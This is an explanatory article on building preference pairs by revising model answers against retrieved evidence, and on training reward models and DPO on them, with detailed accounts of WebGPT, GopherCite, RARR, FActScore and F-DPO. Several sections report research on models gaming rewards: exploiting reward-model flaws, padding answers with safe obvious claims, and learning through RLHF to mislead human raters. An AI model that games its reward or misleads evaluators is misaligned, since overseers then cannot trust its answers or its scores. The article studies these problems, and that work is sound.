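# Rewriting model answers to match retrieved evidence, and training reward models on the resulting pairs

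## Preference pairs, reward models and retrieved evidence

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write fluent text whether or not it is true. They are trained mostly to predict the next word in existing documents, and doing that well does not guarantee accuracy. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues point out in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023) that a model that spreads probability over many possible answers, including wrong ones, can do better at prediction than one that nearly always gives the right answer.

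After that phase, developers usually train the model further on comparisons between two answers to the same prompt, with the better one marked. People usually do the marking, which is slow and expensive when they have to judge factual accuracy. Tian and colleagues cite figures of about nine minutes for professional fact-checkers to check one machine-written biography, and about 2,000 dollars to check 505. Some researchers have therefore tried to get the comparisons from documents. They check an answer against passages from a trusted source, have a model rewrite whatever the passages do not support, and count the rewritten answer as the better of the two.

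### The procedure, step by step

Take an invented case. A user asks for a short biography of Karen Lindholt, a Danish botanist who never existed.

1. The policy, which is the answering model in training, produces the original: "Karen Lindholt was a Danish botanist. She was born in Aarhus in 1871 and taught in Copenhagen."
2. A language model splits this text into claims, short statements that someone can check one at a time. There are five: she was Danish, she was a botanist, her birthplace was Aarhus, her year of birth was 1871, she taught in Copenhagen.
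3. A search program fetches passages about her from a chosen source, say an encyclopedia. These passages are the retrieved evidence.
4. A verifier, again a language model, compares each claim with the passages and labels it supported, contradicted or not mentioned. The encyclopedia gives 1881 as the year of birth, so four claims come out supported and one contradicted.
5. A reviser, which may be the same model under a different prompt, rewrites the answer to fit the passages. It changes 1871 to 1881 and leaves the rest alone.
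6. The two texts now form a preference pair, with the revised version marked chosen and the original marked rejected.
7. A training program fits a reward model to many such pairs, or trains the policy on them directly.

Splitting answers into separate statements matters because one sentence often mixes true and false information. In an example from Tian and colleagues, a model's sentence correctly gives Yo-Yo Ma's birthplace as Paris but calls him a flutist instead of a cellist. Anyone judging the whole sentence would have to call it partly true, and people can easily disagree about what counts as partly true. *OpenFActScore* (2025) gives this as the reason for using statements that each contain one piece of information.

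Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) had already used the three labels in *FEVER*, naming them SUPPORTED, REFUTED and NOTENOUGHINFO. They applied the labels to 185,445 claims, which they made by altering sentences from Wikipedia. *EVER* (Kang, Ni and Yao, 2023) uses the names True, False and Not Enough Information. *Improving Model Factuality with Fine-grained Critique-based Evaluator* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), which presents a system named FENCE, uses Supported, Contradictory and Unverified.

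If a retrieved passage contradicts a claim, the reviser can correct it using the value in the passage, but there is no obvious repair for a claim that the passages don't mention. Such a claim may be false, or true but too minor for the source to include, or the search may have fetched the wrong page. Published systems differ in whether the reviser deletes the claim, replaces it with something the passages support, or keeps it with a warning.

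A claim can agree with its source and still be wrong, because the source may be wrong. For this reason, Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022) mostly avoid the term "fact-checking" in *RARR*, which describes a system that rewrites answers to agree with web pages but does not train any model on the rewritten answers.

### The same steps in standard RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the established way to train on comparisons. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used it for summaries of Reddit posts, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used it for instructions of every kind. A model that has already learned to imitate good answers written by people produces several answers to a prompt, and a paid rater picks the best. In the 2022 paper, raters ranked four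 to nine answers at a time, which gave 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. A reward model then learns to predict the raters' choices, and the model that produces the answers, called the policy, is trained to score well on the reward model.

| Step | Standard RLHF | Revision against evidence |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | The policy produces it | The policy produces it |
| Second answer | Usually the policy again | The reviser, working from the first answer |
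| Ranking | A person chooses | Retrieved evidence decides, by way of the verifier and the reviser |
| Training | Reward model and reinforcement learning, or DPO | The same |

The ranking step defines the method. A human rater weighs accuracy, tone, length and usefulness together. Ouyang and colleagues, for instance, prioritized helpfulness in their training labels. A ranking based on retrieved evidence depends only on whether the passages support the claims.

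The second row of the table also changes, but it doesn't have to. Tian and colleagues sampled both answers from the model and used only the evidence to rank them, choosing the answer with the larger share of supported claims. Samples from the current version of the model being trained are called on-policy. A revised answer usually isn't on-policy, because the reviser has added words the model might never have produced.

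### From pairs to a reward model

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, r. To build it, developers usually copy the model that learned from human-written answers and put a new final layer on it, one that outputs a score where the old layer predicted words. What links the scores to the pairs is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons:

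$$P(\text{chosen beats rejected}) = \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function σ, the sigmoid, turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, and the further the chosen answer's score lies above the other, the closer the result comes to 1. The loss, which training tries to make small, is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, averaged over all pairs:

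$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

For the invented biography, suppose that before training the reward model wrongly ranks the original above the revised version, scoring them 1.2 and 0.4. The difference is −0.8, so the formula gives the revised version a 0.31 probability of being preferred, and the loss is 1.17. After training, the model scores the original at 0.5 and the revised version at 2.0, which raises the probability to 0.82 and lowers the loss to 0.20.

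The size of each correction depends on how wrong the model was. The strength of the correction to the score difference equals one minus the probability, so for this pair it falls from 0.69 at the start to 0.18 at the end. Because only the difference matters, adding 100 to both scores would change neither the probability nor the loss. For that reason, Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores before the next stage so that human-written answers averaged zero.

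The retrieved evidence does not appear in these formulas. The encyclopedia determined which text was chosen, but the reward model receives only the prompt and an answer. From the Lindholt pair, it can learn to score 1881 above 1871 for this one woman. To detect a wrong date in someone else's biography, it can use only what it has already learned and any stylistic features the revised versions share.

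When human raters disagree, a probability of 0.7 in the formula can stand for seven raters in ten. The evidence version has no such interpretation, because the revised answer always beats the original by rule. The loss keeps falling as the gap between their scores grows, so the final gap depends a good deal on when training stops and is a poor measure of how much better the revised text is.

### Training the policy

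With a reward model in hand, the policy can produce new answers and learn from their scores. Maximising the score alone tends to go wrong. The reward model is an approximation with mistakes in it, and a policy under enough pressure will find them. The usual objective therefore subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

$$\text{maximise the average of } \; r(x,y) - \beta\, d(x,y), \qquad d(x,y) = \log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p_0(y \mid x)}$$

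Here x is a prompt, y is the policy's answer to it, and the average is taken over many prompts and answers. The policy gives that answer with probability p(y | x), and the starting model, which stays fixed, gives it with probability p₀(y | x). The drift d is the natural logarithm of p(y | x) / p₀(y | x). Its average over the policy's answers is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The number β sets how much drift lowers the score. If the policy has become 20 times as likely as the starting model to give some answer, d is about 3.0, and at β = 0.1 that answer loses 0.3 of its score.

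According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and keeps its answers close to those the reward model was trained on, where the reward model's scores are most reliable. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still teaches the same objective and adds that the score is usually given once, at the end of the answer, while the penalty is applied at each word fragment. The common algorithm for optimizing this objective is proximal policy optimization (PPO).

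Penalties cannot correct flaws in the labels. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of RLHF to language models, warned that training can reward models for exploiting quirks of the labelling process. When the labels are based on retrieved evidence, those quirks would come from the verifier, the reviser and the source.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the reward model altogether. Their method, DPO, starts from a known solution. For any reward r, the policy that maximises the objective above is

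$$p^*(y \mid x) = \frac{p_0(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

The best policy is the starting model with high-reward answers made more likely. Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one; it runs over every possible answer, so computing it is hopelessly expensive. But one can solve the equation for the reward, writing d* for the drift of this best policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\, d^*(x,y) + \beta \log Z(x)$$

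The Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Z(x) is the same for both answers and cancels. Putting the drift of the policy in training in the place of d* gives the DPO loss for one pair:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\, d(x, y_{\text{chosen}}) - \beta\, d(x, y_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

This is the reward-model loss with the score replaced by the policy's own shift in probability. The method needs no separate reward model, and the policy does not have to generate answers during training. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the method as simpler to implement and more stable to train.

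For the Lindholt pair, DPO starts at a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69, because the policy and the starting model are identical. Suppose that training raises the log-probability of the revised biography by 5 and lowers that of the original by 10. At β = 0.1, the scaled difference is 1.5, which gives a probability of 0.82 and a loss of 0.20, the same as for the trained reward model. Because the loss depends only on the difference between the two changes, it would also be 0.20 if the log-probability of the revised biography fell by 5 and that of the original fell by 20, even though the revised biography would then be less likely than before training.

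Rafailov and colleagues assume that the answers in the data came from the starting model or something close to it. Where that model is not available, they first train one to imitate the chosen answers. Revised pairs introduce a mismatch by design, because the chosen answers come from the reviser instead of directly from the starting model.

Kang et al. and Xie et al. built the two published systems closest to the full procedure. Both groups put rewritten answers into preference pairs and train the policy on them with DPO, without fitting a separate reward model. Their work includes steps one to six in some form and uses the second option for step seven.

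### Measuring the outcome: factual precision

Whether any of this makes a model more accurate depends on how one counts. The usual measure is factual precision, the share of an answer's claims that the evidence supports. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, gave it the form that most later work uses:

$$f(y) = \frac{\text{number of claims in } y \text{ that the source supports}}{\text{number of claims in } y}$$

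The invented original scores 4/5, or 0.8, and the revised version scores 1.0. A model's FActScore is the average of f over the prompts it answers, excluding refusals.

Min and colleagues first checked models' claims by hand. They asked models for biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia pages. One group of annotators split the biographies into claims, which they called "atomic facts", starting from a language model's draft. Another group checked each claim against English Wikipedia and labelled it Supported, Not-supported or Irrelevant. Not-supported covers both claims that the source contradicts and claims that it does not mention, so the two count the same in the score.

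The automatic version uses models instead of people. One model splits the text into claims. A retrieval program finds Wikipedia passages for each claim, and a second model receives the passages, the claim and the question "True or False?". The verdict is whichever of the two words the model gives the higher probability. One variant requires each claim to pass a second test as well, which masks the words of the claim in turn and measures how well a text-retrieving model can fill them back in.

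This approach assumes that nobody can dispute whether the source supports a claim, that every claim matters equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because these assumptions hold reasonably well there. They would not hold for a contested political question.

The automatic score does not measure relevance. Human annotators could mark a claim as irrelevant, and the published tallies add up only if those claims stay in the denominator, so adding them lowered the human score. The automatic check labels claims only as true or false, so a supported claim about the wrong subject passes. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) notes the same gap in VeriScore, a related measure that also credits repeated claims. A model could exploit this without stating anything false, and *Core* (2024) suggests it could do so by listing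 facts that are obvious for the topic or repeating the safest ones.

Weighting all claims equally can hide differences in how much errors matter. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) compares two flawed answers to a question about the number of planets. One says there are nine; the other gives the right number but swaps Earth and Venus in the order. Both get the same precision score, although only the first gets the question wrong. Checking each claim separately can also miss errors in how claims are combined. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) describes a paragraph that presents two men named Dick Hanley, a football figure and a swimmer, as one person. Each claim is true of one of them, so the paragraph scores 100% even though it misleads readers.

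The score's largest omission is completeness. Min and colleagues give the example of a high-precision biography of Mary I of England that explains how she lost her place in the line of succession but not how she regained it and became queen. They recommend publishing the share of refusals and the average number of claims next to the score, which at least shows when a model has become more precise by saying less.

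This matters in practice when training on revised answers, because a reviser can always delete a claim. If it had deleted Karen Lindholt's year of birth, the biography would have had four claims, all supported, and a precision of 1.0, the same as the corrected version. A measure that also counts omissions can distinguish the two. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) introduces one, GAMUT, which uses a list of things a good answer should contain. A missing item scores zero, while a contradicted item loses two points and also counts double in the denominator. If the list is Lindholt's five facts, weighted equally, the original scores 0.33, the version without a birth year 0.8, and the corrected version 1.0.

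## What human raters reward: WebGPT and GopherCite

A document can fully support a statement that is still a poor answer. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from GopherCite, DeepMind's question-answering system. When asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, GopherCite answered, "Because strawberries are the only fruit that wear their seeds on the outside," and quoted a web page with almost the same sentence. Raters marked the answer as supported but not as a plausible reply, although its factual precision would be 1.0.

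GopherCite and WebGPT, an OpenAI system from 2021, are useful for comparing human preference with documentary support because people judged answers that came with evidence attached. Models wrote both answers in each pair, a person chose between them, and both teams trained a reward model on those choices. Neither team used a verifier or a reviser, so the method was standard RLHF except that raters also saw supporting documents.

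### WebGPT

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained versions of the language model GPT-3 to use a text-only web browser. The model could search Bing, follow links, scroll, and copy passages. It then wrote a paragraph-length answer citing those passages. Nearly all the questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five" (ELI5), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

The model first learned to imitate about 6,000 demonstrations by people using the same browser. Contractors then compared about 21,500 pairs of answers, spending about ten minutes on each pair. In the full procedure, they rated how trustworthy each answer's sources were and marked how well the sources supported each claim. They then compared the answers on points such as coherence and unsupported information, and chose the more useful one overall. For most of the project, only the overall choice was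 required in nine out of ten comparisons, and the other steps were optional.

The instructions also ranked the criteria for the final choice, from most to least important: unsupported information, whether the answer addressed the core question, extra helpful information, coherence, and irrelevant material.

Contractors had to decide whether a claim was "supported", meaning that a reliable reference backed it or that it was common knowledge. They did not have to find out whether it was true. Nakano and colleagues thought that independent research would be too difficult and subjective, and that people would agree more easily on whether a passage supports a claim. Even so, contractors agreed with each other only 73% of the time, counting it as half an agreement when one called a tie and the other chose an answer.

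The researchers trained the reward model on about 16,000 of the comparisons. It received the question and an answer with its references, so it could in principle learn to compare a claim with a passage, which a model given only a prompt and an answer could not do. It was trained only on the contractors' final choice between the two answers, because training it to predict some of their other ratings as well did not make it significantly more accurate. Tied pairs had a target probability of 0.5, which pulls the two scores together.

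The best system generated 64 answers to each question and returned the one the reward model scored highest, a method called best-of-64 or rejection sampling. Raters preferred the selected answer to a single answer from the imitation-trained model 68% of the time. For reinforcement learning against the same reward model, the figure was 58%.

Raters also preferred the best system's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, and to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. For the Reddit comparison, the researchers removed all citations and hired new contractors, whom they gave only short instructions. They consider the comparison with demonstrators more meaningful, partly because many ELI5 questions attract only a few low-effort answers.

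On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions, 75% of the system's answers were true and 54% were both true and informative. The system did better than GPT-3 but worse than people.

Nakano and colleagues warn that their procedure rewards a model for picking references that raters will find convincing, even if those references misrepresent the evidence as a whole. They add that citations make an answer look more authoritative, so users may rely on it too much.

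### GopherCite

GopherCite was based on Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters. It answered each question with a short statement and one quotation from a page found through Google Search. Software restricted the quotation to text on the page, so the model could not invent one. People still had to judge whether the quotation supported the answer.

Raters saw two answers to a question, each beside its quotation and the title of the quoted page, but not the web address. They were instructed to use no outside tools and to assume that Wikipedia is always correct. They ticked "plausible" if the answer would be a reasonable reply in a conversation, and "supported" if the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true.

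Raters had to prefer an answer with both ticks to an answer without them. In all other cases they could choose freely, but were advised to favour answers that were helpful, used natural English and required less reading. Documentary support was therefore part of a minimum requirement, and raters chose by preference among the answers that met it.

Menick and colleagues took training data only from raters who had agreed with the researchers' own judgements at least 85% of the time on a test set. In the first round of recruitment, 24 of 100 people met this threshold.

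The reward model had 7 billion parameters and was trained on 33,242 rated pairs. It received the question, the answer and the quotation, but not the rest of the page, so that it had the same information as the raters. Its training loss was the average of two parts, one for predicting which answer the rater preferred and one for predicting whether an answer had earned both ticks. The team used the model for reinforcement learning and for picking the best of up to 64 answers. They also had the system reply "I don't know" when the reward model's score fell below a threshold.

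The table gives the share of answers that raters judged both plausible and supported. The short questions came from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries.

| | Short factual questions (115) | ELI5 questions (121) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised model, first answer | 50.4% | 36.4% |
| After reinforcement learning, first answer | 60.9% | 46.3% |
| Best result with selection by the reward model | 80.0% | 66.9% |
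| Answering only 70% of questions | over 90% | over 80% |

With so few questions, the 90% confidence intervals on the first three rows extend 6 to 8 points either way. The gain from selection is well outside that range. Answers from the dataset's human annotators scored 83.5% on the short questions, so the best system came close to them. Training on human choices clearly improved how well the documents supported the answers here, but these raters could see the documents and were told to put support first.

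The same paper has some of the best evidence that an answer can be supported by its quotations without being true. Menick and colleagues had people rate one set of GopherCite's answers to TruthfulQA in two ways. When raters saw the quotations, they judged 59.3% of the answers plausible and supported. When raters instead saw the answers without quotations, next to trusted correct and incorrect answers, they judged only 22.2% truthful and informative. The original Gopher, without this training, had scored 21.2%.

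When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. When asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it answered "burn them" and quoted a summary of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. Raters accepted both answers as supported, although their comments suggested they knew such claims were not literally true. Menick and colleagues attribute part of the problem to requiring answers to be supported by quotes. Hardly anyone publishes a page denying that Red Bull makes people grow wings, so the system has little to quote for the true answer.

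WebGPT may have scored much higher than GopherCite on TruthfulQA partly because its rating rule was looser. Its raters could accept common knowledge without a reference, and they were supposed to consider how reliable a source was. But the two teams used different models and rating procedures, so the scores alone can't show whether the rule made a difference.

### What raters reward besides truth

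Raters usually have no quotation next to the answer. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) measured how much accuracy counts in raters' overall judgements. Crowdworkers checked 900 texts (news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides) for ten kinds of error. A separate group rated the same texts from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. The researchers then fitted a regression to predict the overall rating from the errors.

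Refusing to answer lowered a text's rating most, while factual errors lowered it much less. Crowdworkers also agreed less about factual errors than about any other kind of error, with an agreement score of 0.64, compared with 0.94 for refusals. This would make sense if spotting a factual error takes much more effort than spotting a refusal.

Some of the texts answered a different prompt from the one shown. The mismatch doesn't affect whether their statements are true, and crowdworkers were told to judge truth in absolute terms, but they still reported more factual errors in these texts. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form a general impression first and let it influence their judgement of each error.

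A second experiment varied the models' tone through hidden instructions to respond either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or assertively, as if they were experts. Crowdworkers checked 1,500 texts, and the researchers examined a subset to estimate the true error rates. Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more when the text was assertive. They reported more factual errors in cautious texts than in ordinary ones, whereas the researchers found fewer, apparently because cautious texts were shorter and made fewer claims. These comparisons exclude refusals, which rose from 3.5% to 24% under the cautious instruction.

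Assertiveness and overall quality ratings had a correlation of 0.68. This does not prove that confident wording raises ratings, since better answers may also sound more confident. The evidence that RLHF makes models more assertive is even weaker, because it rests largely on one model, Llama 2 13B Chat, which people found more assertive than the others at the same level of quality. The finding about missed errors is firmer, although the researchers acknowledge that their own checks are not an unbiased standard either. It suggests that confident false answers have an advantage over hedged true ones when raters are not given a source.

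### The dispute over RLHF and misleading answers

A policy trained on such choices could learn to sound correct when it is wrong. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) claims that ordinary RLHF has this effect unintentionally. Earlier studies had mostly produced misleading behaviour on purpose, for instance with rewards designed to be easy to exploit. This one measured how accurately people judged a model's answers to programming problems and questions about long stories, before and after RLHF. It reported that training made the model more convincing but no better at the tasks.

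Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll wanted to build on this work and found serious problems in its code, which they describe in a 2026 ICLR Blogposts article, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* In the story task, the policy chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The code cut each story to at most 482 tokens, and GPT-4o classified 86 to 88% of the questions as no longer answerable from the shortened stories. The reward model received only the question, the two answers and the argument, without any of the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding plausible but could not check whether it was correct.

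They repeated one version of the story experiment with a newer model and a prompt for step-by-step reasoning, and gave both the policy and the reward model the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed around 50% in the original experiment.

They then removed the story but kept the other changes. Accuracy fell back to little better than chance, which shows how much the story mattered, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. The missing story alone therefore cannot explain that pattern, and the change of model or prompt must have contributed.

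The original paper's first author told them that the reward model was not given the story because human judges in earlier work had not seen all of it either. They reply that those judges had other help, and that the original paper never mentions leaving the story out. They did not repeat the study with human raters or retrain a model on the programming task, where the code had cut off about a third of the prompts.

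They also accept that, in general, optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. They say this has already happened in products trained on user feedback. The strength of the effect in ordinary RLHF with paid annotators remains uncertain.

The reward model's fault is relevant to training on retrieved evidence because a reward model that isn't given the documents has a similar weakness.

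### Swapping labels when the preferred answer is false

If raters sometimes choose the false answer, a developer can look for those pairs and reverse their preference labels. In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) give the example of a question about the capital of Australia, where annotators may prefer a confident sentence about Sydney, "its largest and most iconic city", to the correct one-word answer, "Canberra."

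The researchers began with about 80,000 preference pairs from Skywork, a collection with labels from both people and models. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, gave every answer a label h, which was 0 for a fully factual answer and 1 for any other. It worked from the question and the answer alone, without retrieved evidence. The rule for each pair uses the difference between the labels:

$$\Delta h = h_{\text{rejected}} - h_{\text{chosen}}$$

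If Δh is −1, the chosen answer is false and the rejected one is factual, so the two swap places. If the labels are equal, the original preference stays the same, even when both answers are false.

The method, called F-DPO, then trains the policy directly, with no separate reward model. It adds a penalty λ to the DPO loss for pairs in which only the chosen answer is factual:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{F-DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,d(x, y_{\text{chosen}}) - d(x, y_{\text{rejected}}) - \lambda\,\Delta h\,]\big)$$

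In the Lindholt example, standard DPO with β = 0.1 brought the loss down to 0.20 by opening a gap of 15 between the drifts of the two biographies. With λ = 100, the value used for the main results, the loss at that gap is 8.5 and the pull on the policy is still almost at its maximum. The loss would not fall to 0.20 until the gap reached 115. The penalty therefore keeps the policy learning from factual differences long after standard DPO would have nearly stopped.

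Chaduvula and colleagues also added artificial pairs by having a model insert two or three plausible errors into correct answers, the reverse of correcting an answer to fit evidence. After swapping, the training data contained 45,000 pairs. In 20,000 of them, the chosen answer was factual and the rejected one was false.

The researchers tested the swap and the penalty separately on five models. The table shows the share of answers that GPT-4o-mini scored below 5 out of 10 for factuality.

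| Model | Before training | Standard DPO | Swap only | Penalty only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 3.6% | 3.2% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 28.0% | 15.0% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 17.6% | 15.0% | 8.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 26.0% | 23.4% | 15.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.4% | 8.8% | 6.8% |

Standard DPO made four of these five models worse than before training, which fits the idea that ordinary preference data can reward false answers. Swapping labels improved on standard DPO by 2 to 6 points in all five models. The penalty helped more than the swap in every model except Gemma-2-9B. F-DPO beat standard DPO in all seven models of the full set, but the smallest Gemma model was still slightly worse than before training.

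These figures probably overstate the method's benefit, since GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and graded the results. Its grades correlated with human grades at 0.8 on a sample, but its factuality grades reflect more than facts. It gave one answer 1 out of 10 for factuality because the answer complied with a request to break an agency's encryption, and it gave a refusal 9. A model trained on its labels could score higher by matching GPT-4o-mini's preferences.

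Results on other questions are more modest. On TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions, which have fixed correct answers, Qwen2.5-14B went from 50.0% to 58.5% with F-DPO and fell to 47.2% with standard DPO. On AlpacaEval, a set of 805 general prompts, error rates were already low for most models. Compared with the untrained models, F-DPO lowered the rate in four cases and raised it in three, mostly by a point or less.

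### What each standard can rank

| | Human preference | Documentary support |
|---|---|---|
| A good answer is | the one a rater would rather have | one whose claims the passages back |
| It often misses | errors that take effort to check, especially in confident prose | irrelevance, omissions and poor explanation |
| An answer can exploit it with | an assertive tone or convincing references | obvious facts or literal readings of slogans and fiction |
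| When two answers are equally well supported | the rater can still choose | it gives a tie |

Documents cannot be used to rank answers by tone or to judge whether an explanation suits a ten-year-old. Two letters of condolence, for example, can contain the same facts even though one is kinder. Creative writing is a worse fit, because no source supports most of the claims in a short story, and a reviser that removed them would remove most of the story. Chaduvula and colleagues' method does not use documents, but they still recommend it for factual and safety-critical tasks rather than creative ones.

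Quoting a source on a matter of opinion can make one view look settled. Menick and colleagues list this as a limitation of GopherCite, along with quoting one study when several others failed to reproduce it. Sources can also narrow an answer when nothing is in dispute. When Nakano and colleagues collected 64 WebGPT answers to the question of what a wedding looks like, 20 contained the word "America" or "American", and only four focused on another named culture. A rater who knows other kinds of wedding can notice what is missing, but checking each claim against the cited pages would find nothing wrong.

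There is a good case for using human raters even where facts are the main concern. Raters saw that the strawberry answer explained nothing, and they can consider whether a source is joking. Much of the evidence against them comes from settings where they had to judge accuracy without a source. GopherCite's raters had a quotation to read and clear instructions, and a reward model trained on their choices raised the share of plausible and supported answers from about half to 80% on short questions. However, each comparison took ten minutes for WebGPT, and a one-sided selection of references can still mislead raters.

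Under both GopherCite's instructions and the label-swapping rule, a difference in support or accuracy can decide a pair, and human or model preference decides most of the rest. Pairs made by revising an answer to fit evidence skip the preference step, so the revised version is labeled better even if the reviser made it duller or cut the part the user wanted.

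## Rewriting an answer to fit retrieved documents: RARR

Gao and colleagues designed RARR to change an answer as little as possible, rather than make it agree with a document by copying the document. RARR checks a finished answer against web pages, edits only what they contradict, and otherwise keeps the wording and structure. Each run produces an original and a revised answer, the two texts a preference pair needs, although Gao and colleagues did not train on them.

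### How RARR edits a sentence

Gao and colleagues illustrate the process with a sentence about a British children's comedy: "Millie Inbetween premiered on 24 February 2014 on CBBC." PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters, first turns the sentence into search questions: "When did Millie Inbetween premiere?" and "What channel was Millie Inbetween on?" RARR uses these questions instead of a list of claims. The prompt gives PaLM six worked examples. RARR runs this step three times and pools the questions to cover more of the text.

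RARR sends each question to Google Search and splits the top five pages into four-sentence passages. A smaller model then picks the passage most relevant to the question. For the question about the premiere, it picks a fan site's statement that the first series began on 1 October 2014.

PaLM then acts as the verifier. For each question, it writes out the answer implied by the text and the answer implied by the passage, and compares them. Here the dates differ, so PaLM, now acting as the reviser, identifies the words to change and rewrites the sentence with the October date. The passage for the second question confirms that the show was on CBBC, so RARR makes no edit for it. RARR handles the questions in order and applies each edit to the text left by the previous one.

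The reviser sometimes rewrites far more of a text than it should to match the evidence, so RARR rejects any edit of more than 50 characters or more than half the length of the original. At the end, it selects up to five passages that together best cover the questions and returns them with the revised text as an attribution report.

Searching with questions helps avoid confirmation bias. One text included the claim that California produces the most peaches. Searching for that sentence turned up an article with the same claim, while searching for "Which state produces the most peaches?" turned up a newer article in which the answer was South Carolina.

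The verifier checks for disagreement, so a claim that the passages don't mention usually stays in the text. Gao and colleagues list this as a limitation because, while some of these claims need no source, others are made up and the reviser should have removed them.

### Attribution and preservation

Attribution is the share of a text's sentences that the evidence fully supports. For each of the n sentences, a rater decides whether at least one passage in the attribution report A supports everything it states, and gives a score of 1 or 0:

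$$\text{Attr}(y', A) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{score}(s_i, A)$$

Here y′ is the revised version and s₁ to sₙ are its sentences. A sentence gets no credit if any detail in it is unsupported, which makes attribution stricter than factual precision. The original two-sentence Lindholt biography, with one wrong date, has a factual precision of 0.8 but an attribution of only 0.5. For development, the researchers replaced the raters with a model whose scores correlated with the raters' scores at 0.74.

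Preservation compares the revised version with the original, y. Raters first judge whether the revised version keeps the original's intent, meaning the same type and amount of information, whatever the factual details. I is 1 if it does so completely and 0 otherwise. The second part uses the Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other:

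$$\text{Pres}(y, y') = I(y, y') \cdot \max\!\left(1 - \frac{\text{Lev}(y, y')}{\text{length}(y)},\; 0\right)$$

The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two:

$$F = \frac{2 \cdot \text{Attr} \cdot \text{Pres}}{\text{Attr} + \text{Pres}}$$

A reviser can get perfect attribution by replacing the answer with text from a retrieved page, since the page supports its own text, or perfect preservation by returning the answer unchanged, errors included. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two scores, so copying a page gets a score of almost zero. Returning the answer unchanged can still get a fair score if the original already had some support.

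### Results against two earlier editors

Gao and colleagues compared RARR with two earlier systems. EFEC, from 2021, is an editor trained to correct claims using Wikipedia. LaMDA, a Google dialogue model, drafts a reply, searches for evidence and writes a second reply. The comparison used three sets of 150 texts: PaLM's answers to search queries from Natural Questions, PaLM's step-by-step reasoning on yes/no questions from StrategyQA, and LaMDA's replies in conversations from QReCC. All figures are percentages based on human ratings.

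| Texts | Editor | Attribution, before → after | Intent fully kept | Preservation | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search queries | EFEC | 35.4 → 48.3 | 16.0 | 10.4 | 17.1 |
| | LaMDA | 18.3 → 30.4 | 26.0 | 21.1 | 24.9 |
| | RARR | 35.4 → 43.4 | 90.0 | 83.1 | 57.0 |
| Reasoning | EFEC | 24.5 → 51.7 | 6.0 | 3.8 | 7.1 |
| | LaMDA | 15.8 → 27.0 | 40.0 | 33.7 | 30.0 |
| | RARR | 24.5 → 31.5 | 92.6 | 84.6 | 45.9 |
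| Conversations | EFEC | 13.2 → 48.7 | 39.7 | 23.7 | 31.9 |
| | LaMDA | 16.0 → 27.1 | 21.3 | 12.0 | 16.6 |
| | RARR | 13.2 → 28.3 | 95.6 | 78.1 | 41.5 |

EFEC raised attribution most in every set, but usually lost the original's intended meaning. One original said that Justice Ashok Kumar Mathur headed India's 7th Central Pay Commission, which began in 2014 and reported in 2016. According to the evidence, the commission reported in November 2015. RARR changed 2016 to 2015, a single character out of about 130, and attribution rose from 50% to 100%. EFEC cut the text to one sentence saying that the commission was created in 2014. That sentence also had 100% attribution, but raters gave it 0% for preservation because it left out both Mathur and the report. LaMDA produced a chatty new sentence about minimum pay, which scored zero on both measures.

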